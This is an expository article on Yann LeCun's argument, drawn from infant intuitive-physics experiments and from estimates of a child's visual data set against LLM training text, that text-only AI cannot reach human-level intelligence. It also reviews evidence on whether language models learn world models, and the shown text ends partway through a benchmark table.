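# Yann LeCun's infant learning argument against text-trained AI

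## LeCun's argument and the infant experiments behind it

Yann LeCun is a computer scientist at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks. He was chief AI scientist at Meta until the end of 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), a Paris start-up. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. LeCun argues that babies learn how the physical world behaves mainly by watching it, months before they can speak. He concludes that AI trained only on text cannot reach human-level intelligence, and that machines should learn from video and other sensory data instead.

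LeCun criticizes large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network trained to predict the next token, usually a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. This is a form of self-supervised learning, in which the correct answers come from the data itself. Here, the correct answer is the token that actually comes next in the text. LeCun does not object to self-supervised learning, but he wants to apply it to video, using a design he calls JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture). A JEPA hides part of its input, such as a video frame, and predicts a representation of the missing part, which is a list of numbers that a network computes from it, instead of trying to redraw it.

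A JEPA should eventually learn a world model, a phrase people use in two ways. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, the slides of an April lecture at Brown University, defines it as a causal model that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it, and predicts the outcome. Other researchers use the phrase in a weaker sense, for any structure inside a network that mirrors facts about the world, whether or not the network uses it to predict what an action would do. "Internal model" is a better name for this weaker sense. A network could hold an internal model of a kitchen, with the cup on the table and the table on the floor, and still be unable to predict what happens if someone pulls the tablecloth.

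### The argument in steps

In his talks, LeCun usually shows a chart of infant development, then compares the number of bytes reaching a child's eyes with the number in an LLM's training text, and then gives his verdict on LLMs. As premises and a conclusion, his argument is roughly as follows.

1. Infants acquire basic knowledge of how objects behave in their first year, before they have language.
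2. They acquire it mostly by observation.
3. This knowledge underlies common sense, which human-level intelligence requires.
4. Text does not carry enough of this knowledge.
5. So an AI system that is to reach human-level intelligence must learn from sensory data.

The infant evidence is relevant only to the first two premises. If both are true, they show that watching the world is one way to get physical common sense, but not that it is the only way. The "must" in the conclusion therefore depends entirely on the claim about text. The infant evidence still matters because LeCun uses it as an existence proof that a learner can get physical common sense without reading.

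LeCun has made much the same argument for over a decade. Bloomberg's *The Future of Computers Is the Mind of a Toddler* describes him, then 54 and running AI research at Facebook, standing a pen on a table, holding his phone in front of it and making the pen vanish by sleight of hand. A one-year-old gasps at this, but a baby of a few weeks does not react, and LeCun said the AI software of the day did not either.

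LeCun turned the argument into a research programme in February 2022. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) quotes his hypothesis that knowledge gathered by observation, with very little interaction, may be the basis of common sense. The post adds that at around nine months, babies work out that unsupported objects fall. LeCun's position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, followed that summer. Its first figure is the chart of infant development, and it proposes the JEPA. In his 2026 talks, LeCun makes the same argument but states its conclusion more strongly. At Brown, he said that LLMs are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world," as The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026) reported. In *World Models*, a talk at ETH Zurich, LeCun (2026) said that infants learn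 "mostly" by observation in their early months, and that training on text alone would never produce anything like human intelligence.

### Where the ages come from

The chart is by Emmanuel Dupoux, a cognitive scientist at the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales in Paris and at Meta. The version LeCun showed at New York University, in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025), runs from birth to 14 months. Its entries on physics and objects are object permanence (the expectation that things still exist when out of sight), solidity and rigidity, stability and support, gravity together with inertia and conservation of momentum, shape constancy, and natural kinds. Psychologists call such everyday expectations intuitive physics. The chart also includes social abilities, such as tracking faces and telling helpers from hinderers, and actions, such as pointing, crawling and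 walking.

LeCun's slide credits Dupoux but names no experiments. *IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Dupoux's group that does cite them, prints a version of the chart, explains that each box stands for an experiment, and gives the ages in its text. According to the paper, infants divide what they see into solid objects within days of birth; it cites a study of newborns by Valenza and colleagues. At two to four months, they grasp object permanence and expect objects to move on continuous paths, with citations to Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist now at Harvard, and her co-workers. At six months, they grasp stability, support and causality, for which the paper cites experiments by Renée Baillargeon of the University of Illinois and a paper by Saxe and Carey. Shape constancy comes at ten to twelve months, with a citation to Xu and Carey.

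That passage gives eight to ten months as the age at which infants understand gravity, inertia and conservation of momentum. It cites no source for this, even though it is the entry LeCun relies on most.

The ages also vary between accounts. Garrido, a Meta researcher who works with both men, reads the chart as placing shape constancy at fourteen months in the slides *Learning to understand intuitive physics from natural videos*. LeCun's favourite illustration of gravity, which he used again in Zurich, is a toy car that is pushed off a platform and seems to float. He says a six-month-old barely notices, while a ten-month-old stares. But the car has nothing under it, so the event is at least as much a test of support, which Riochet and colleagues put at six months. The age an experimenter finds probably depends on how demanding the event is. "Nine months" is therefore an approximation that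 covers several results. The claim that physical expectations come before speech still holds, because most children say their first words at about a year and nearly everything on the chart is earlier.

### What a long look can show

Nearly all of these ages come from one method, violation of expectation. The experimenter shows an infant a possible event and an impossible one and measures which the infant looks at longer. The classic example is the drawbridge experiment.

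The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget dated the start of object permanence to about nine months, because younger infants who see a cloth put over a toy do not lift the cloth. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) suggested that these infants might know the toy is still there but be unable to search for it. Searching requires two actions in sequence, moving the cloth and then grasping the toy, and infants only start to chain actions of any kind at about nine months. They therefore designed a test that required only looking.

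The infant sat on a parent's lap in front of a wooden screen with its hinge on the floor. The screen swung up and over through 180 degrees, away from the infant, and back again, with nothing in its way. It repeated this until the infant was bored, which the experimenters defined as a drop of at least half in looking time over three trials in a row, compared with the first three. Most infants needed seven or so trials. Then a yellow box with red stars went behind the screen, and the infant saw two events in alternation, three times each. In the possible event the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event the screen rose, hid the box and carried on through the full 180 degrees, straight through the space where the box stood, and then came back to reveal the box intact. (The trick depended on a one-way mirror and a second, identical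 stage without a box. Switching the lights swapped one stage for the other.)

The infants have already tired of the 180-degree swing, so an infant for whom the box stops existing once it is out of sight should look longer at the 120-degree swing, which is new. An infant who keeps the box in mind should look longer at the 180-degree swing because it is impossible, even though the movement is familiar.

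The 21 infants, aged between 4 months 24 days and 5 months 26 days, looked longer at the impossible event (F(1,83) = 13.66, p = 0.0004). The preference held across all three pairs of trials, whichever event came first. The observers who timed the looks could not see the events. In a control experiment, 22 other infants of the same age watched the same two movements with the box off to one side, where the screen could not hit it. These infants showed no overall preference (F(1,88) = 0.67, p = 0.42), although those who saw the 180-degree swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials. In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) later found the same preference at four and a half months, but at three and a half months only in infants who habituated quickly.

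Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) challenged this interpretation in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*. They repeated the rotating screen experiment with 36 infants but varied what the infants saw first. One group habituated to a 180-degree swing with no block, another to a screen that stopped at a block, and a third to the impossible event. All the infants then saw all three events, plus a 120-degree swing with no block. The researchers concluded that preferences for both novelty and familiarity drove the looking times. On this account, the infants in the original experiment may have looked longer at the impossible event because it contained the swing they already knew.

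The 1985 control experiment is a partial answer, since those infants were just as familiar with the swing and showed no lasting preference for it. The brief preference on the first pair is harder to dismiss. It helps that other experiments produced similar results without a drawbridge. Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed four-month-olds objects that passed behind two narrow screens, either continuously or with a gap in the path, and then showed them displays of one object or two. The infants' looking was consistent with the principle that one object travels on one unbroken path. When the experimenters made an object emerge too early or too late for its speed, they found no evidence that infants used the timing to tell one object from two. So infants do seem to have the expectation at four months, though it seems rather narrow.

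In *Infants' Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion*, Kim and Spelke (1992) tested 16 infants of about seven months. One group first got used to a ball that sped up on its way down. They were then shown a ball that slowed down on its way up, which is consistent with gravity because the acceleration is still downward, and a ball that sped up on its way up, which is not. The infants looked longer at the ball that sped up, even though speeding up was familiar and slowing down was new. They showed this sensitivity a couple of months earlier than LeCun's figure for gravity. Infants grasp inertia later. In *Early knowledge of object motion* (1994), Spelke and her co-workers found that infants of four and six months did not seem to expect a moving object to keep to a smooth path. At eight and ten months this expectation was appearing but was still weaker than the expectation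 of continuity.

A longer look shows that an infant tells two events apart and, with good controls, suggests that one of them went against a prediction. It does not show how the infant represents the object, or whether the infant can do anything with the knowledge. A five-month-old who stares at the drawbridge, for example, will still not lift a cloth to get a toy in Piaget's task. Riochet and colleagues likewise point out that a test of this kind measures prediction errors, so a machine could pass it and still be unable to use its predictions. LeCun's world model predicts the results of *actions*, but the looking experiments support something closer to the weaker notion, an internal model that generates expectations about passing events.

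### Learned, or there from the start

Psychologists have disputed the word "learn" more than any other in LeCun's argument. LeCun reads the chart as a record of learning. Spelke, who ran many of the experiments, explains much the same evidence with her core knowledge hypothesis, that infants are born with, or mature into, a few basic systems for reasoning about such things as objects, agents and places. The *Precis of What Babies Know*, a summary of her book, describes these systems as working from birth, automatically and unconsciously, and representing things that can't be seen directly, such as the solidity of an object nobody has touched. Later learning adds to this core without replacing it. On this view, infants grasp continuity firmly at four months because it is part of the core, while their grasp of inertia is still shaky at ten months because they have to learn it.

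However, those who think infants learn these expectations can explain the same order. Objects often swerve, bounce and roll to a halt, but they never jump from place to place. Any learner that tracked regularities would first pick up that objects don't jump, because that rule has no exceptions.

The age at which an ability appears also doesn't show whether it is innate or learned. Milk teeth come through at around six months without any learning. An ability that appears at nine months may do so because some part of the brain has matured, or because eyesight has sharpened, since infants are short-sighted at birth. An ability that appears at two months need not be innate, because a two-month-old has already spent several hundred waking hours looking at things. Dupoux's chart shows the ages at which abilities appear, so on its own it cannot establish that infants learned any of them.

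Researchers can control a chick's experience of objects from hatching, which they can't do with a baby from birth. In *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks* (2011), Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara reared newly hatched chicks alone with a small object, on which the chicks imprinted as if it were a companion. The chicks learned to rejoin the object when it went behind a screen. When they then had to choose between two screens, only one of which had a slant, height or width that could hide the object, they chose that one. Chicks that had never been able to touch or peck the object did equally well. Chicks hatch ready to walk and feed themselves, unlike human newborns, but the result still shows that a brain can come to reason about hidden objects with very little to learn from. LeCun remarked in Zurich that most animals get intuitive physics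 faster than human infants do. He offered this as a fact about learning, but one would also expect animals to get it quickly if much of the knowledge is inherited.

The best evidence for learning comes from cases where the outcome depends on what the infant encounters. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik give two examples in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026). Infants of six months can tell individual monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces. Newborns distinguish speech sounds from many languages, and between six and twelve months they get better at those of their own language and worse at the rest. A maturational timetable alone can't explain this, because it can't anticipate that a baby will grow up hearing Japanese. The evidence for learning about objects is less direct. Baillargeon's group found that infants of four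 and a half months notice when a tall object disappears behind a short container, but don't notice when it disappears inside one until about seven and a half months. A general, built-in grasp of solid objects should cover both cases. Baillargeon (2001) tried to reconcile such failures with Spelke's claim. An intermediate position, in which infants inherit some structure and learn a lot more piecemeal, seems the most plausible.

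If Spelke is right that core knowledge is innate, LeCun's claim about text still holds, since that knowledge would come from evolution rather than reading. But infants would no longer be proof that watching is enough, because natural selection would have prepared their brains before they began to watch, and a network that begins with random numbers has no such preparation. Researchers can test directly whether such a network can learn the same knowledge from video, and LeCun's test case is V-JEPA, the version of JEPA trained on video.

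A second difficulty with "mostly by observation" is that infants also learn by acting. At two or three months an infant can hardly move anything, so if it has learned about hidden objects, it has learned by watching. But this is also the age at which it is hardest to rule out that the knowledge is inherited. By eight or nine months, learning is the more natural explanation, but infants are by then grabbing things and may also have learned by handling them. LeCun himself describes a baby in a high chair who throws every toy on the floor and watches it land, "doing the experiment" on gravity, at the age he gives for understanding it. He adds that babies can learn about gravity from observation alone, and cites the floating car as evidence, but that test shows only what ten-month-olds know, not how they learned it.

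Dupoux and two colleagues, including LeCun, concede most of this. They divide learning into System A, which learns from observation, and System B, which learns from action. System A takes in data, hides part of them, and adjusts itself to predict the hidden part. They write that it struggles to tell causation from correlation because actions play no role in that objective. A learner that had only ever watched umbrellas and rain could predict each from the other but could not find out that opening an umbrella does not make it rain. System B can find this out by intervening and observing the result, but it needs huge numbers of trials, a weakness that System A's predictions can help with. The paper adds a controller, System M, that uses signals such as prediction error and uncertainty to switch between watching, acting and planning. Its basic rules would be hardwired, as they suppose evolution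 has hardwired them in animals. They note that even newborns choose what to watch, turning toward faces and voices, and that no animal starts life with a randomly wired brain.

Dupoux and colleagues also class language model training as System A, with text as the thing observed. The trouble with cause and correlation therefore counts against a network trained only on video just as it does against one trained only on text, a consequence that LeCun's talks tend to leave out. The case for video over text has to come from a difference in what the two kinds of data contain.

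## Comparing what a child sees with what a language model reads

The difference LeCun talks about most is quantity. In his lecture at Brown, he compared the text used to train a typical LLM with the data a child's eyes have sent to its brain by age four, and found that the child had received slightly more.

LeCun estimates that the training text contains 3 × 10¹³ tokens, or about 2 × 10¹³ words. At three bytes per token, that makes 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or 90 terabytes. Someone reading 250 words a minute for nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to read it. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Its two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them, and LeCun assumes that each fibre carries one byte per second, which gives a total of about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

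LeCun's comparison two years earlier put the child much further ahead. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) used different inputs and concluded that a four-year-old had seen 50 times more data than an LLM.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of text | 1 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Text, in bytes | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Child's waking hours | 16,000 | 16,000 |
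| Optic nerve fibres | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per second per fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Child's visual data, in bytes | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Child's data divided by the LLM's | about 50 | about 1.2 |

LeCun's estimate for the text grew by a factor of 4.5, partly because training sets had grown and partly because he now allows three bytes per token. His estimate for the child shrank by a factor of ten, entirely because he lowered the rate per fibre. If he had changed only that rate, the child's total would still have been more than five times the text total. On the 2026 figures, a child needs about 12,500 waking hours to match an LLM, which it reaches shortly after its third birthday, compared with 300 hours, or about a month, on the 2024 figures.

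### What the optic nerve carries

LeCun's slides do not explain the lower rate, but it has better support than the old one. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) placed guinea pig retinas on an array of electrodes and showed them films of natural scenes. They recorded from ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve, and found that the average cell of each type sent between 6 and 13 bits per second. The total for the guinea pig's roughly 100,000 ganglion cells was 875,000 bits per second, or just over one byte per second per cell. A human retina has about ten times as many ganglion cells, so they estimated that it sends data at roughly the rate of an Ethernet connection.

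The human figure is an extrapolation that assumes each cell's signal is independent of its neighbours'. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the signals overlap, so the true total is probably lower. The two eyes also see much the same scene. A post on the forum LessWrong that reworks LeCun's 2024 figures counts the second eye as adding only a fifth as much new information as the first. Applying that adjustment alone to the 2026 figures would put the LLM slightly ahead.

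LeCun's 2024 rate of 20 megabytes per second is close to the most that two optic nerves could carry. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that one optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits per second, or 25 megabytes per second for two. They assume a million fibres per nerve, each firing 50 times a second under particularly strong stimuli, with two bits per spike. But the guinea pig cells averaged only three to eight spikes a second when they were shown natural scenes, so LeCun's newer figure describes what the nerves probably carry in ordinary viewing.

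The result also depends on where the information is measured. Zheng and Meister estimate that the cones, the eye's colour-sensitive receptors, have a capacity of 1.6 billion bits per second per eye. At that rate, the child would have received more than 200 times as much data as the LLM. They estimate that people take in and act on information at only about 10 bits per second, which would give a four-year-old about 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of the LLM's text. The optic nerve is a reasonable place to measure, since nearly everything the brain learns by sight passes through it.

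### Nine months of looking

LeCun's calculation covers a child's first four years, whereas the infant evidence mostly concerns the first nine months or so. He gives no figure for that period, but one can be calculated from his 2026 rates. An infant who is awake for 11 hours a day has about 3,000 waking hours by nine months, and so has received about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, less than a quarter of the data in the LLM's text. By two months, after perhaps 500 waking hours, the infant has received about 4 per cent as much as the LLM. Even this is an overestimate, because young infants see poorly.

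If LeCun's current figures are right, infants acquire intuitive physics from less data than an LLM gets, so their advantage must come from the kind of data or from the way their brains use it. Under the 2024 figures, a nine-month-old would have seen ten times as much data as an LLM, so the amount of data could have explained why babies understand objects.

### Redundancy

Raw bytes are a poor measure of information. At LeCun's rate, a baby who looks at a blank ceiling for an hour receives about seven billion bytes, almost none of which carry new information. Video is especially repetitive because each moment looks much like the one before.

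Text can be compressed too. Zheng and Meister use a classic estimate that English carries about one bit per character. At four characters per token, the LLM's 90 terabytes would shrink to about 15. The nerve rate from Koch and colleagues already measures information rather than storage, so compressing only the text would leave the child with nearly eight times as much data as the LLM. But a fair comparison would also have to remove the overlap between neighbouring fibres and the repetition from one minute to the next, and it is hard to say how much would be left.

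*Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), a set of notes on LeCun's argument, reports that he answers the charge of redundancy by saying that self-supervised learning needs it. Such a learner can predict the hidden part of its input only if the rest contains clues. A video of pure static offers nothing to learn because no pixel helps predict any other, whereas in a video of a rolling ball, the first second limits what can happen in the next, and a learner that uses this to make predictions has learned something about motion.

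This is a good reason not to dismiss video for being repetitive, but it doesn't make the byte count a good measure. The ceiling is highly predictable, yet a child learns no more from watching it for an hour than for a minute. Bytes don't measure how much learnable structure the data contain, which is what matters. LeCun's own design makes the problem worse. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he describes a camera panning around a room and says that a system might predict a wall but never the texture of the carpet. A JEPA is supposed to discard such details, yet the bytes that encode them count towards the child's total.

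Plentiful data are not necessarily easy to use. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun says that he had worked on prediction from video for at least ten years and was surprised that a simple form of prediction worked so well for text. Self-supervised learning from video turned out to be much harder.

The amount of data a learner takes in tells us very little about how much it learns. Zheng and Meister give an extreme example. Experimenters raised kittens among vertical stripes, which partly reorganised the wiring of their visual cortex. If a kitten's brain fully absorbed the fact that edges now fell within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, it would have learned log₂(180/40) bits, or about two. All that looking may still have been necessary. "Hidden objects still exist" is also a very short rule, and an infant might need hundreds of hours of examples to learn it.

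### Text as distilled experience

Lex Fridman raised a different objection in that 2024 interview with LeCun. He said that language is already compressed and may hold enough accumulated wisdom for a system to build a world model from it. The sentence "Unsupported objects fall" takes up 25 bytes with its full stop. A child's optic nerves carry that much data in about a hundred-thousandth of a second, but what the child sees in that time doesn't contain the rule. People had to watch many things fall before anyone could write it down.

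LeCun replied that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, though a simulated one would do, and that the environment is much richer than anything language can express. He said language only approximates people's perceptions and mental models. For example, people don't need words to imagine rotating a water bottle 90 degrees. He added that one most probably can't build a world model by predicting words, because language has too little bandwidth. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* reproduces a later passage in which he argued that people understand each other's words because they share an experience of the world that LLMs lack.

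The appeal to shared experience is much stronger than the appeal to bandwidth. A reader who has dropped things gets more from "unsupported objects fall" than a system that has only processed text in which "drop" and "floor" appear near each other. Bandwidth matters only if intelligence requires the missing details, and LeCun often argues that good thinking consists of throwing details away. One of his favourite examples, which he used with Manyika, is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. It predicts the pressure of a gas while ignoring the position and speed of every molecule. The law is also a piece of text, and a textbook would teach it better than a long video of a balloon. But people rarely write down what everyone can see, so a collection of text might cover the gas laws many times and still leave out how a tablecloth drags a cup.

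### Children who cannot see

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher commenting on the LessWrong post, noted that these comparisons leave out blind children. He recalled, without checking, that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the sensory data that reaches the brain. Yet people blind from birth, and deafblind people, are basically as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that depend directly on the missing sense. If his percentage is right, a blind four-year-old has received at most about 10¹² bytes, or roughly 1 per cent of the LLM's text.

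LeCun told Fridman that touch has a "similar bandwidth" to vision, with sound a little lower. He does not seem to have been thinking of blindness, but the remark would serve as a reply to the example of blind children. If this is correct, a blind child still receives about as many bytes as a sighted child gets through its eyes. The claim is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's estimate, and neither man gave a source. Either way, blind children handle objects, bump into furniture and drop things, so they do not learn from text alone. They do show that a child can become intelligent without the large amount of visual data on which LeCun bases his calculation.

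Blind people also know a good deal about how things look. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny asked 20 people blind from birth, and two groups of sighted people, to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups largely agreed on everything except colour. If blind people only remembered what others told them, colour should have been among their best features, because sighted people found it the easiest to put into words. The researchers concluded that blind people infer much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. This gives defenders of language models some support, since it suggests that a learner can work out visual facts it has never perceived, although the blind participants, unlike an LLM, had a lifetime of touching things.

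### What evolution supplies

LeCun's calculation starts at birth, so it leaves out whatever the child inherits. That inheritance looks trivial in bytes. According to Zheng and Meister, the human genome holds at most about 0.8 gigabytes of information, only part of which concerns the brain. By age four, a child has taken in more than 100,000 times that much visual data.

But a learner with a small amount of built-in structure can need much less data. Zheng and Meister's example is the retina, where the genome specifies about 100 types of neuron and repeats each type across the whole visual field, so the eye need not learn separately how to handle each point. Convolutional networks, the image-recognition systems with which LeCun made his name, similarly apply one small set of numbers at every position in an image, so a network that detects an edge in one corner can detect it in the others without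 further training. If infants inherit something similar for objects, as the core knowledge hypothesis holds, then the calculation counts as learned from experience knowledge that evolved through natural selection over hundreds of millions of years.

The LessWrong post describes an experiment that shows how much prior expectations matter. Dubey and colleagues (2018) took a simple video game and disguised its familiar features, in one version turning it on its side so that gravity no longer pulled downwards. When they masked the main visual cues about objects all at once, players took more than 20 minutes to finish instead of under two. Human beings learn new tasks quickly largely because they expect the world to work in certain ways. However, the players had been shaped by evolution and also had years of visual experience, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

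### Words heard and words read

An LLM trains on far more language than a child hears. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that a child has heard between 6 million and 60 million words by the age of five, depending on how much the people around them talk. A 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week has encountered only about 400 million. LeCun puts an LLM's training data at 20 trillion words, at least 300,000 times the five-year-old's total.

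Children therefore learn much more from each word, and their other experience probably helps. A child who hears "cup" has usually seen and held one. Frank lists sensory experience as one possible explanation, along with inherited knowledge and learning through conversation with adults who simplify their speech and respond to what the child does. He also warns that researchers tend to give children easier tests than they give LLMs. The gap in words is good evidence that LLMs learn inefficiently, but it doesn't show that adding vision would fix this. A system that needs 300,000 times as many words may still reach the same ability if it has them.

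LeCun's calculation best supports his claim that sensory data are plentiful. People upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes, and useful text is much scarcer. But his 2026 figures don't support his other claim, that text is insufficient. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his view that the child and the largest model have taken in about the same amount of data. If 10¹⁴ bytes are enough for a four-year-old, a lack of data cannot explain the failures of an LLM trained on nearly as many bytes.

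## Whether a model can learn how the world works from text

If the amount of data is not the problem, LeCun's case against text must rest on what text leaves out. In the January 2022 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, he gave the example of someone putting an object on a table and then pushing the table. Any listener knows that the object will move with the table. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so a machine trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". He also thought it hopeless to write such facts down by hand, as the Cyc project had been trying to do for decades.

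A year after the prediction, GPT-4 handled this kind of question easily, as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024). GPT-4 is very unlikely to have learned the answer from the interview, since most of its training data dates from September 2021 or earlier. But it could take in images as well as text, so its success does not prove that text was enough.

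LeCun has a general reply to successes like this one, which Gamble summarises in *AI for the Real World*, an interview published by an investor in his company. The reply is that LLMs accumulate facts and grow familiar with the questions people ask, so they look smarter without gaining a deeper model of reality. That may be true, but in 2022 LeCun made a different claim, that the information was not in the text at all. If a model can retrieve the information, it was in the text, and the dispute is about what the model does with it.

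Novels describe jolted tables, spilled wine and waiters who stumble with full trays. A model that could find what these scenes have in common would not need to read a sentence saying that objects on a table move when the table is pushed.

### Text as a projection of the world

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known explanation of how a network might do this. In a public conversation in March 2023, the day after GPT-4 came out, he called text "a projection of the world" (Miessler, *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model*, 2026). He said a network has to learn some representation of the process that produced the text in order to compress the statistical correlations between words really well, even if it seems to learn only those correlations. He made the same point to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that year, saying that predicting the next token well means understanding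 the reality that led to it (New Savanna, *How far can next-token prediction take us?*, 2024).

A little probability shows why this could work. Suppose that what a writer puts next depends on some state of affairs *z* that the text has not spelled out, such as whether a glass is still on the table. The best possible prediction of the next word *w*, given the text so far *c*, is then

p(w | c) = Σ_z p(w | c, z) · p(z | c)

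An ideal predictor would work out how likely each possible situation is, then weight what a writer would say next in each by that likelihood. A real network need not make this calculation, and it can predict many words correctly by memorising phrases. But there are far more possible stories about glasses and tables than any network could store, and a single rule about what rests on what improves its predictions in all of them. Training favours whatever reduces prediction error, so it should tend to favour learning the rule.

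LeCun himself gave an example of this when he asked Fridman to consider a sentence about one animal chasing another in the savannah, with both names blanked out. Lions attack bigger prey than cheetahs do, so the two blanks depend on each other. He objected that the language models he was describing filled in the blanks independently. An LLM that writes one token at a time doesn't have this flaw, because it picks the prey after the hunter. To pick well, it needs some information about what cheetahs eat. LeCun also declined to dismiss such models as "just statistics", since he thought it quite possible that intelligence is a particular kind of statistics.

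The formula also implies that a learner can't distinguish two states of affairs from any amount of text if both lead people to write exactly the same words. This makes it hard to learn things that people find too obvious to write down. A learner can infer some of them from other text, as with the table, but the exact feel of a slipping plate may have almost no effect on what people write.

New Savanna makes the more sweeping objection that text comes from people's thoughts about the world, so a network that predicts text can approximate only those thoughts and has no access to the world itself. This proves less than it seems to, because people's ideas about tables are good enough for them to lay one without breaking anything, and a machine that had acquired the same ideas would know a great deal about tables. Text is a projection of the world, but so is the flat image on the retina, and the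 important question is which facts each projection preserves. Text even has an advantage over silent footage for learning about cause and effect, because it is full of reports of what somebody did, what happened next and why.

Miessler (2026) endorses Sutskever's argument mainly on Sutskever's authority, which adds no evidence. Dubois (2026) gives a more substantial defence in the opinion paper *From Tokens to States*, arguing that LeCun confuses an LLM's interface with its representation. Tokens are the LLM's inputs and outputs, but any model of the world would be in its internal activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output, and researchers can look for it there.

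### Board games, taxis and planets

The classic search of this kind used Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip their opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on about 20 million randomly generated games, each written as a list of moves. The network was never given the board or the rules, yet the move it rated most likely was almost always legal. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the network's activations, and these were largely accurate. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a disc as having changed colour, the network began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it was using its internal representation of the board to predict moves.

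In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a simpler, linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, could work out the state of the board if it labelled discs "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. Dubois puts the accuracy above 99 per cent and cites similar results for networks trained on chess moves and for Llama 2, a full-sized LLM whose activations encode where places are and when events happened.

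These experiments establish a world model in the weaker of the two senses, that of an internal model. Othello-GPT also comes close to LeCun's sense, because each move is an action that changes the board. But Othello is an unusually easy case, because a list of moves completely determines the position, whereas a novel leaves out nearly everything about the room in which it is set.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks could then produce valid routes between two points nearly every time. The researchers tested whether the networks had also learned a coherent street map. If two routes end at the same corner, for example, a network with a map should allow the same turns after both. The networks often failed such tests, and when the researchers reconstructed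 the map implied by their answers, it contained streets that do not exist, some of them passing over others. A network trained on shortest routes almost always reached its destination under normal conditions, but did so only about two-thirds of the time when the researchers forced a detour at about one turn in a hundred.

A network trained on random wanderings through the city handled detours much better than one trained on shortest routes. Similarly, in Othello, a network trained on random games did well on the coherence tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. Drivers who take the shortest route and players who try to win show only a small part of what is possible. Human writing is also purposeful, so these results give some experimental support to the worry about what people leave unsaid.

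The taxi study tests something close to LeCun's sense, since a turn is an action and the next corner is its result. Vafa and colleagues' second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), involves no actions. They trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. Newton's law of gravity produces these orbits, so the researchers trained the network further to predict the forces on the planets. The forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law. The best-fitting formula the researchers found for them was nonsensical, and it differed between sets of solar systems. The network had apparently learned rules of thumb that worked for orbits but for little else.

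This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee understanding, which weakens Sutskever's argument. But the orbit network learned from coordinates, not prose, so its failure raises doubts about learning by prediction in general, including LeCun's proposal to learn from video by prediction. The networks in both studies were also small and trained on only one kind of data. An LLM is trained on textbooks that explain gravity as well as stories about dropped plates, and it is harder for a rule of thumb to fit both.

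### Models that also see

Many defenders of LLMs would now say that the question is out of date, because the leading models also train on images and often on video. If developers add this sensory data because text alone leaves gaps, they have accepted much of LeCun's conclusion about data. They still deny that the gaps call for a new design, since a network can predict tokens that stand for patches of an image much as it predicts words. When Fridman asked about combining language and vision in 2022, LeCun said that it interested him in the short term but did not address the important problem.

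Whether such models use their visual input is a separate question. *ChronoPhyBench* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with videos of real physical events. The models answered multiple-choice questions in three conditions: with the video, with the video and a text that contradicted it, and with no video. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | With video | Text contradicts video | No video |
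|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 90.1 | 44.0 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 48.6 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.4 | 69.4 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.2 | 93.7 | 95.0 |

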